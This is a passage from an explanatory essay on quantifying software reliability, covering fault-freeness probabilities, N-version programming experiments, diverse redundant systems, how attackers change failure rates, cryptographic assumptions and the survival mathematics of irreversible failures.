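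*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for assessors who can give probabilities for several ranges of *q*, and for records that include failures. It shows that a single failure undermines a claim based on *p* alone, because the failure proves that the program has a fault and the assessor has said nothing about how unreliable a faulty program might be. The worst-case chance of survival then falls to zero and stays there, however long the program later runs without failing.

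An assessor can avoid this with evidence for a fallback claim, such as some probability that the program fails between once in a million and once in 100,000 demands. Confidence can then recover after a failure, but only to the level justified for a program that fails once in 100,000 demands, which has about a 90% chance of surviving the next 10,000. Strigini and Povyakalo think the sudden loss of confidence is realistic. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, its makers usually withdraw and repair it, which creates a new product with its own *p*.

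### How much evidence survives a change

Evidence from before a change counts for less when engineers are only fairly confident that the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence carries over when the software stays the same but its surroundings change.

In their example, a driverless car has operated through a winter and continues into summer in the same city. For each season, the assessor is initially 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one traffic scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The aim is to show that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios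 raises that confidence to at least about 89.9%.

The researchers estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add less and less evidence, because it cannot show whether summer is no more dangerous than winter. The ratio would differ with other starting beliefs.

The 2026 calculation does not cover changes to the software itself. Salako and Muhammad cite 2024 research that combines the old version's operating record with confidence that the software is fault-free. It found that the old record can strengthen predictions while the new version has not yet run much.

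### Where could the value of *p* come from?

For most software, *p* is close to zero. Bertolino and Strigini thought a value above 90% was plausible for an extremely simple and heavily checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or when the claim covers only a specific kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. The AI-written proofs of 2026 extend the second case to far more programs, but mostly for crashes and memory errors.

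Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a certain group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives should prevent. But people judge probabilities well mainly when they get frequent feedback. Strigini and Povyakalo give weather forecasters and bookmakers as examples. A certifier sees relatively few systems and may never learn which of them contained faults.

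*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, proposes recording every doubt about a safety argument and reducing confidence in its conclusion by the significance of the doubts that remain. This makes the judgement easier to challenge. But the survival formula requires an absolute value for confidence, and according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values their method gives for high-level claims and recommend using them only for comparison.

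Another approach is to count earlier successes. Under the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule from the discussion of testing, eight fault-free products out of eight would give a *p* of 90% for the next, and 98 out of 98 would give 99%. But nobody can know that a past product was fault-free, only that it has not failed yet. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore work from the operating experience of similar systems. An assessor must still argue that the new system is similar to those systems.

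Engineers could also estimate how many dangerous faults a program had before verification and what share the verification catches. If there were four faults and a proof had a 95% chance of catching each, the chance of catching them all would be 0.95⁴, or 81%. Reaching 90% would require a 97.4% chance for each fault. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the necessary data, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

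The audits of verified software described earlier provide a little of this evidence. They found very few faults in the proved parts, but each also found some elsewhere in the system. A proof can therefore justify a high *p* for the component it covers, but only a much lower one for the whole product.

The safety record of certified aircraft software before the 737 MAX fits a high *p*, but it would also fit software with faults that rarely matter or that pilots usually overcome. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX as a case in which a carefully checked safety claim was badly wrong. They say such claims fail "every now and then", and call for companies and regulators to study how often they fail and how badly. Until somebody does, a figure such as 90% for certified software is only an informed judgement.

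### The doubt that remains

If *p* is 90%, the remaining 10% doubt is hard to remove by running the system. Operation without failure gradually rules out faults that would have caused a failure by now, but a fault that causes one failure in a trillion demands would almost certainly cause none in a million. So in the worst case, the predicted chance that the system never fails stays at 90%, however long it has run without failure.

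The risk in the near future does fall. With *p* at 90%, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.039 divided by the number of clean demands so far. After 1,000 test flights, it is about one in 25,000. Reaching one in a billion would take 39 million clean flights. That is about one twenty-fifth of what an assessor would need when starting from near ignorance, but it is still most of the A320's record up to 2014.

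Early in a system's life, this doubt can matter far more than the certified failure rate. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which assessors are 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion demands, and sure that it fails no more than once in a thousand even if they are wrong. The upper limit on the risk at the next demand is:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is a worst case, 10,000 times the certified limit, and the researchers think wrong claims are usually not very dangerously wrong. Still, tightening the certified limit to one in a trillion would barely change the result, while halving the 1% doubt would halve it.

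## Can several independent systems together reach what one cannot?

If nobody can show that one system fails rarely enough, engineers can add a second system that does the same job. Suppose each system fails on one demand in 10,000, and either can keep people safe without the other. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same demand only once in 100 million:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

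About 30,000 demands without failure would support the one-in-10,000 limit for each system with 95% confidence. Testing the pair as a whole to one in 100 million would take 300 million demands. Multiplying the two limits therefore seems to replace that test with two much smaller ones, but only if the systems fail independently.

It is often reasonable to assume that parts that wear out fail independently, especially if they have separate housings and power supplies. This assumption fails completely for two copies of one program, because they contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write different programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least two fail together is 3p² − 2p³,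 which is far less than *p* when *p* is small.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Two such programs already controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two others disagreed. Some advocates expected a vote among the programs' outputs to make up for less reliable programs, and one suggested that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order.

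Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write their own version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

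The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that the million inputs were equivalent to about 20 years of use.

Six versions never failed, the average version failed on about 0.07% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times in the million tests, compared with the roughly 127 times expected if versions with these failure rates had failed independently.

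To check that this was not chance, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability *P* that more than one version would fail on a given input if all failures were independent. With *n* tests and *K* coincident failures, the test statistic is:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = 100.5

The count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. More than 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

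The gap between prediction and result was even wider for failures shared by three or more versions. If the versions had failed independently, a million tests should have produced less than one such case. There were 704, including two in which eight versions failed on the same input.

Some pairs of programs would have been useless as backups for each other. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and each time a particular Irvine version failed too. Another Irvine version failed 260 times, but never at the same time as any Virginia version, so it would have been an excellent backup for any of them. Only running the tests could have shown which versions to pair.

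About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. The students made these mistakes separately, even though the specification was clear on both points.

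### The dispute over the experiment

The harshest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students. Avizienis wrote that the results measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also said that the programs were too small and poorly tested, and that experiments at UCLA had found few shared faults.

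Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that those experiments with published failure rates had produced much less reliable programs. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a Virginia student with no professional experience. More testing might not have helped either. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults behind coincident failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

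The most recent UCLA experiment counted identical faults, not coincident failures. Two versions can fail on the same input because of different faults, and a vote then goes wrong just as it would with identical ones. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The strongest reply came from a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. It tested 20 programs developed in much the same way as UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that their failures were independent. Even one good counterexample shows that engineers cannot take independence for granted, but this result does not establish how strongly the failures of professionally written programs are linked.

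Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three versions failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the share of all potential programmers whose version would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. The average of θ(x) over all inputs, *p*, is the failure probability of a typical version.

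Two programmers chosen at random both fail on input *x* with probability θ(x)². For any particular input, then, their failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, so we have to average over all of them:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The independent figure is p². The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true.

Suppose one demand in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each version then fails on one demand in 10,000. Both fail on:

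1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

Both versions fail together on one demand in 100,000, which is a thousand times the rate of one in 100 million we would get if they failed independently. If we learn that one version has failed, we know that the demand was hard, so the chance that the other has failed rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Each further version reduces the failure probability only tenfold, so it would take five versions, any one of which could save the system, to reach one in 100 million.

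Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how the difficulty of inputs varies in practice, so they tried several possible patterns. In one, single versions failed on about two inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty included, it took 17 versions.

Voting can make a wrong answer more likely. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, the majority of three versions will be wrong on that input about 65% of the time, and adding more versions raises that percentage. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's patterns, seven versions were more reliable than any larger number.

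An error in the specification is the extreme case because it can mislead every programmer. If Rushby is right about why flight software fails, separate teams working from the same requirements would reproduce most of the failures that matter.

### Making the versions deliberately different

Separate teams may still think alike, so engineers can also require them to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the probability that both versions fail becomes:

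p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood also derives this possibility in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. The table uses the earlier example, in which one demand in 1,000 is hard for each version and each fails on a tenth of its hard demands.

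| Overlap between the demands that are hard for each method | How often both versions fail |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in ten the same | 1 in a million |
| Only as many the same as chance would produce | 1 in 100 million |
| None the same | Never |

In all four cases each version fails once in 10,000 demands, so testing the versions separately would not distinguish the cases. Engineers can make a large overlap less likely. For example, nuclear protection systems often have one channel that responds to temperature and another to pressure. But engineers usually have to guess how much overlap remains.

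Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions now that large language models can write programs cheaply. If one model writes them all, the versions may fail on the same inputs. Using several models might help, but it is unknown how much, since they were trained on much of the same code.

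### Why tests cannot confirm independence

Butler and Finelli explain why testing can't show whether two versions of a very reliable system fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the real figure were once in ten million hours, testers could run the pair for 100 years and have a better than 90% chance of never seeing a coincident failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would claim a failure rate a thousand times too low.

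Directly ruling out that two versions fail together would take as much testing as showing that a single system meets the same target, so the second version would have saved no work. Knight and Leveson got a clear result only because their programs failed often enough to observe. Such experiments can refute independence for moderately reliable programs, but they can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

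### A complex system beside a simple one

Diverse software has a good record in service. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that Airbus aircraft had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure in the systems that used it. But such a record comes too late to help decide whether to approve a new system. Littlewood and Rushby looked for an arrangement that assessors could evaluate beforehand, and found one in which the two systems are very unequal.

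System A does a complicated job and probably has faults, so its developers claim only a low probability of failure. System B is so simple that it may have no relevant faults at all. Either can bring about a safe state, as with the two shutdown systems at the Sizewell B reactor, which prompted the idea. Littlewood and Rushby proved that:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

If system A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 99% chance that system B is fault-free, the probability that both fail on the same demand is at most one in a million.

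If B is fault-free, it never fails, so both can fail only if A fails and B has a fault. If we cautiously assume that a faulty B fails every time A does, the probability that both fail on this demand is the probability that A fails on it and B has a fault.

A's probability of failure can be multiplied by B's probability of having a fault because B either has a fault or does not, whichever demand arrives, so a hard demand cannot make a fault more likely. Multiplying the two systems' probabilities of failure usually gives the wrong answer, because A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, which raises the chance that B will fail on it too. The proof already covers the case where B's failures, if it has any, all fall on the same demands as A's.

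The one-in-a-million figure is an average over the assessor's doubt. Any actual pair either never fails or can fail, at worst as often as A alone, in which case B adds no protection. The chance that the pair ever fails is therefore at most 1%, however long it runs.

B does not have to be completely fault-free. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" second system. If there is a 99% chance that B fails at most once in a billion demands, the limit for the pair rises only from one in a million to 1.001 in a million.

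The assessor still has to justify the 99%, and fault-freeness is difficult to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby think it credible that suitable software has between a one in 100 and a one in 10,000 chance of containing a fault, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. The assessor's doubts about A and B may also be connected. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the job, the assessor should worry that B's developers misunderstood it too.

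*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) deals with such connections by assuming the worst about them. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B has at most a one in 10,000 chance of containing a fault. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the pair fails at most once in 100 million demands. The claim is strong, but the 15% doubt is larger than the doubt about either system alone.

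### What the two systems still share

Two systems can fail together for a common cause, such as a broken sensor that feeds both, a fault in the mechanism that connects them, or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for this, *C*, and cautiously assume that the pair is certain to fail if a common cause exists:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, which is also the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends for common causes. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a one-in-100 chance of having a fault, the total is:

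1/100,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/50,000

If the developers then made A ten times better and B a hundred times less likely to contain a fault, the product would fall a thousandfold, but the total would only halve, to about one in 100,000. That is still a hundred times the one in ten million required of Sizewell B's protection system as a whole. Littlewood and Rushby chose a large *C* partly to cover any connection between doubts about A and doubts about B, though they think assessors might justify a much smaller one for a very simple pair.

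Redundant systems on aircraft have failed from common causes. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London made an emergency landing in Amsterdam because the tanks feeding two of its engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel. Each rated its own health, and the aircraft used the one with the higher rating. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. The ratings did not take this into account, so the aircraft did not use the working parts of the other computer.

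A separate device had detected the low fuel level and raised an alarm. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and its rules counted at least one as still working. The same mistaken definition of a healthy computer therefore blocked the backup's alarm.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend that a simple monitor check what matters for safety, such as whether the tanks feeding the engines contain fuel, rather than whether the main system is following its own requirements. Such a monitor can catch mistakes in those requirements. It can also raise false alarms, and if either of two systems can shut down a reactor, unnecessary shutdowns become more frequent. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's designers suppressed the separate fuel warning to avoid false alarms. After the incident, investigators recommended that the warning never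 be suppressed.

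## Why does an attacker change what a low failure rate is worth?

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. A failure rate is an average over the inputs a program normally receives:

failure rate = sum over all inputs of (how often the input arrives per hour) × (1 if the program fails on it, otherwise 0)

An attacker changes how often each input arrives. If ordinary use triggers a fault once in a billion hours, that fault adds almost nothing to the failure rate. But an attacker who knows the triggering input, and can send it, can cause the failure at will.

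*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage broke into a car through its CD player. They made a digital song that played perfectly on a PC but overflowed the memory of the car's player, which let them run their own code. Decades of ordinary listening would probably never have revealed the fault. An attacker can also use one fault against many machines. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a highway and disabled its transmission, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

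Redundancy also loses some of its value. Two programs that fail together on one demand in 100 million give little protection against someone who can find and send one of those demands. Fault-freeness keeps its value if the claim covers everything an attacker could send, because the attacker then has no fault to find.

### One fault against all of them

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example of how far this can favour the attacker. In it, a large program has a million faults, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Any one fault alone would meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but one of the million appears about every 1,000 hours.

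An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year therefore finds about one fault a year. A defender who can test for 10 million hours finds about 10,000. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's fault is:

1 − e^(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1%

Anderson wrote that the defender finds 100,000 faults and has a 10% chance of finding the attacker's. Both figures are ten times what his inputs give, so the correct ones strengthen his argument. The defender has done 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and has almost certainly missed the fault the attacker found. A 99% chance of finding it would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 460 years at the same pace, and the attacker would find another fault every year.

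The defender has only a 1% chance of having found the same fault as the attacker because each fault shows up so rarely, while the attacker succeeds because there are so many faults to find. If the program had only 10,000 faults, the defender would still have a 1% chance of having found any particular one, but the attacker would need about 100,000 hours to find one. Anderson considers this case, in which only 1% of the bugs matter for security, and answers that the attacker could recruit 100 volunteers. With 100 faults, the attacker would need 10 million hours, as many as the defender has.

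Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound, N/(eT), extends this to faults of any rarity. If a program starts with *N* faults and the defender tests and repairs it for *T* hours, an attacker who then searches in the same way for *t* hours finds, on average, at most:

N × t / (eT)

With a million faults, 10 million hours of defence and 1,000 hours of attack, the attacker can expect to find at most about 37 faults. With four faults, as in Praxis's smart card project, the expected number is at most about 0.00015, so the attacker has at most a one in 6,800 chance of finding any.

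Anderson mentioned two other possible solutions. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a large class of faults at once, as memory-safe languages now do. Or software companies could make the security-critical part of a system small enough that they could find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that they would, because this would make applications harder to write and so drive developers away.

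### How often two people find the same fault

The example also depends on different testers finding different faults. Two searches seldom overlap when every fault is equally rare, but real faults vary widely in how rare they are, and everyone tends to find the easiest ones. In the earlier example based on Adams's data, 1,000 months of use and repair cut the failure rate by almost 90%, so an attacker who searched by using the program normally would then find new faults only about a tenth as fast as before the repairs.

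People sometimes find the same vulnerability independently. In 2014, researchers at Codenomicon and at Google each found Heartbleed, a missing check in the OpenSSL encryption library. Fisher and colleagues explain that the flaw let attackers steal secret keys without leaving a trace.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how common this is. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 exploits, or working attacks, for vulnerabilities that had been secret. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities and put the figure at 15% to 20%. This rate may be higher because the data came from popular software that many people search for bugs. Both figures are well above the 1% in Anderson's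 example. Still, at 5.7% a year, about three-quarters of an attacker's finds would remain secret after five years.

These studies predate capable AI bug-finders, which could increase the overlap if both sides use the same one. Suppose a tool finds a certain fault in 30% of its runs. A defender who runs it ten times before releasing the program has a 97% chance of finding that fault. But if the tool finds a fault in only one run in 1,000, ten runs have a 99% chance of missing it. If the program has 1,000 faults like that, an attacker needs about one run to find one of them, so Anderson's asymmetry applies again.

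An attacker may also have a newer model or a tool that finds different bugs. Google's fuzzer and its AI system, for example, found different bugs from each other. Someone has to fix the bugs the defender finds, and Anderson joked that Microsoft would start ignoring the defender's reports because there were so many. A published fix can show attackers where to look on machines that don't have it yet.

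Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders lose a race against attackers to find bugs and should prove critical software correct instead. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The argument is persuasive for a program with very many rare faults, but much less so for a small program with few faults left.

### Does every security system eventually fail?

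In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which states that no system is 100% secure and that "every security system will eventually fail", including those that have not failed yet.

They generalise this claim from a long list of past failures, including picked locks, escapes from supermax prisons, cloned credit cards and broken cryptographic protocols. Despite its name, they do not derive it. The list shows that some systems of each kind have failed, but not that every system will. No observation could count against the claim either, because they advise waiting longer, and a system that has held for a century may still fail tomorrow.

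A chance of failure every year also doesn't make eventual failure certain. If the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year after, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%. If it stays at 1%, failure is certain in the long run, but most systems are in use for a limited time. The claim that a system will eventually fail gives no rate, so we can't use it to distinguish a system likely to fail next year from one likely to last a million years.

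The prediction probably still holds for large, complicated systems, for the reason Anderson's example shows. Small systems with proofs are a harder test of it. HACMS, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, built verified software for vehicles and had professional attackers try to break into it.

The attackers first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could order a quadcopter in flight to ignore its operator, and they could also crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved that the new version was memory-safe and dropped any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in.

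DARPA's *HACMS* describes a similar result with Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Boeing's engineers had thought it was immune to cyberattack, but the attackers reached its flight-control computer. After researchers rebuilt the software, six weeks of attacks failed. DARPA then gave the attackers control of the section that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots on board.

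The trials excluded physical access to the vehicles, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. Six weeks is a short record. By the earlier formula for a clean record, an assessor who began with almost no knowledge of the system would give it an even chance of surviving another six weeks of equally skilled attack, and about a 2% chance of surviving five years. The comparison with the original software is more informative, because attackers with the same access and time had broken into the original. Confidence about attacks that nobody has tried has to come mainly from the proofs.

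These trials can't show that nobody will ever break in. But if the proofs and their assumptions hold, attackers have few routes left, such as stealing credentials, exploiting the hardware or breaking the cryptography that checks the credentials.

### A cipher that no computer can break

For one kind of cipher, the one-time pad, there is a proof of secrecy that holds however long an attacker works and however powerful the attacker's computer is. The sender combines each bit of the message *m* with one bit of a random key *k*:

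c = m ⊕ k

The symbol ⊕ means that the result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The receiver applies the same key again to recover the message. An eavesdropper who intercepts *c* can find a key that turns it into ATTACK and another, equally likely, that turns it into DEFEND. Every message of the same length has exactly one such key, so the intercepted text reveals nothing except the length:

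P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that the one-time pad keeps messages perfectly secret. The proof assumes that the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, known only to the sender and receiver, and never reused. If the sender uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two intercepted texts to cancel out the key. The Soviet Union reused some pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of many messages as a result. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering, since anyone who can alter the intercepted text can flip bits in the message.

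The secrecy of a correctly used pad is therefore a counterexample to the "theorem". A defender of the theorem could fairly reply that a whole organisation's security also depends on the people who make, carry and destroy the keys, and that such people have often failed. But the evidence for this is past failures, and even if every similar system had failed, the rule used earlier for successful projects would make the next failure likely but not certain.

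### When the mathematics is an assumption

Secret keys as long as all the data people send would be impractical for the internet, so most of its security relies on mathematical problems that seem to take too long to solve. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method whose security probably depends on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, but nobody has published a proof that it must be slow on an ordinary computer. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

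Proving the code correct does not remove this assumption. Apple has proved that its cryptographic code follows the official standards. If somebody found a fast way to break the algorithms in those standards, the proofs would remain valid, but every correct implementation would be insecure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say whether the weaknesses were the same or which algorithms were affected. They withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a discovery that was new, valid and relevant to algorithms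 in use.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from advice by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the weaknesses probably affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use to set up secure connections. The advice still allows RSA with long enough keys, which SMBlog takes as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Neither inference has official confirmation.

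According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The discovery therefore changed how much confidence anyone could justify in the algorithms, not how strong they were. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded an encryption company, argues that confidence must come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But decades of scrutiny by people are better evidence of what people can find than of what a new kind of searcher can find, just as successful Ariane 4 flights were little evidence that Ariane 5 would work.

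Both companies are moving their systems to newer standards that use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. These standards also rest on unproved assumptions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of mathematical problem they rely on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that against the current standards the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The group still recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker would have to break both. This is another form of redundancy, and it has the same weakness, since one advance in mathematics might defeat both schemes at once.

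Replacing an encryption algorithm protects only future messages, because an attacker can record earlier ones and decrypt them decades later. This is a problem for the NSA, which wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

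## What changes when a failure cannot be undone?

Once an attacker has read a secret message, no repair can make it secret again. When failures are irreversible like this, an average failure rate can hide the chance of a single ruinous failure. Engineers also can't improve the system in the usual way, by waiting for a failure and fixing its cause.

How much irreversibility matters depends on who suffers the failure. An air crash is final for the people on board, but other aircraft keep flying, and investigators' findings can be used to make them safer. Boeing, for example, redesigned the 737 MAX after two crashes. A regulator responsible for thousands of aircraft can therefore still use an average failure rate and learn from failures. Neither is possible if the first failure destroys everything the system was meant to protect, as a nuclear war started by a false alarm might.

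### When an average misleads

Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round of a game, with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average result grows by a factor of 1.8 each round. After 20 rounds, the average is more than 127,000 times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 12% chance of having any money left. After 100 rounds, that chance is about one in 38,000. The average keeps rising because the few gamblers who never lose a round would win enormous sums.

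A gambler who stakes only a tenth of their money each time can recover from a loss. Eighteen wins and two losses would multiply the starting amount by 4.5. The average result after 20 rounds is 4.7 times the starting amount, far lower than before, but nearly every gambler who plays this way comes out ahead.

A failure rate of one per hundred years is also an average over a long series of failures and repairs. If the first failure is final, there is no such series, and the useful figure is the probability of getting through the whole period without a failure.

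### Surviving a risk that never reaches zero

If the chance of failure is *p* in every period, the chance of surviving *n* periods is:

(1 − p)^n

This tends to zero however small *p* is. It is tempting to conclude that any irreversible failure that can happen eventually will, but the formula assumes that the risk never falls. If the chance of failure in year *i* is p_i, given that the system has survived until then, the chance of surviving *n* years is:

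(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If failure isn't certain in any single year, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A system with risk p of failing in a given year survives that year with probability 1 − p, which is never greater than e^(−p). The chance of surviving n years is the product of these probabilities, so it is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the total is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than one half, and a system that survives that year has a better than even chance of never failing.

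If a system's risk of failure starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to 0.1 over the first decade, 0.05 over the second, 0.025 over the third and so on, for a total of 0.2. The system has about an 82% chance of never failing, even though its risk is above zero every year.

Now suppose a system has run for ten years without failing, and its risk in year *t* is 1/t. Its chance of reaching the end of year 1,000 is:

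10/11 × 11/12 × … × 999/1,000 = 10/1,000 = 1%

By then the risk is down to 0.1% a year and still falling towards zero, but it falls too slowly. The sum of the yearly risks, 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13 and so on, grows without limit, so the chance of survival also falls towards zero.

| Risk of failure | No failure by year 100 | By year 1,000 | By year 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
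| 1/t in year *t*, after ten years without failure | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% a year, halved every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| One in a million every year | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A constant risk of one in a million makes failure certain eventually, but for about the first 200,000 years it gives a better chance of survival than the halving risk. For a system with a limited working life, the total risk over that life matters more than whether the total would be finite if the system ran forever.

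An assessor who starts from near ignorance and has only failure-free running as evidence predicts the 1/t risk. The forecast chance of survival falls to zero because the assessor initially assigns no probability to the system being free of faults. If the assessor assigns a positive probability to this, the forecast stays above a fixed level greater than zero.

The total risk under the k/t curve for large programs under repair is also infinite, so continued bug fixing doesn't guarantee a finite total. For the risk to keep halving, engineers would have to keep finding improvements without being able to learn from the failure itself.

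### What waiting is worth

If an irreversible step might turn out badly, it can be better to wait until more is known. Two papers published in 1974 brought this idea into economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored afterward. Preserving the area and deciding later about development has extra value if people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits. Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too readily.

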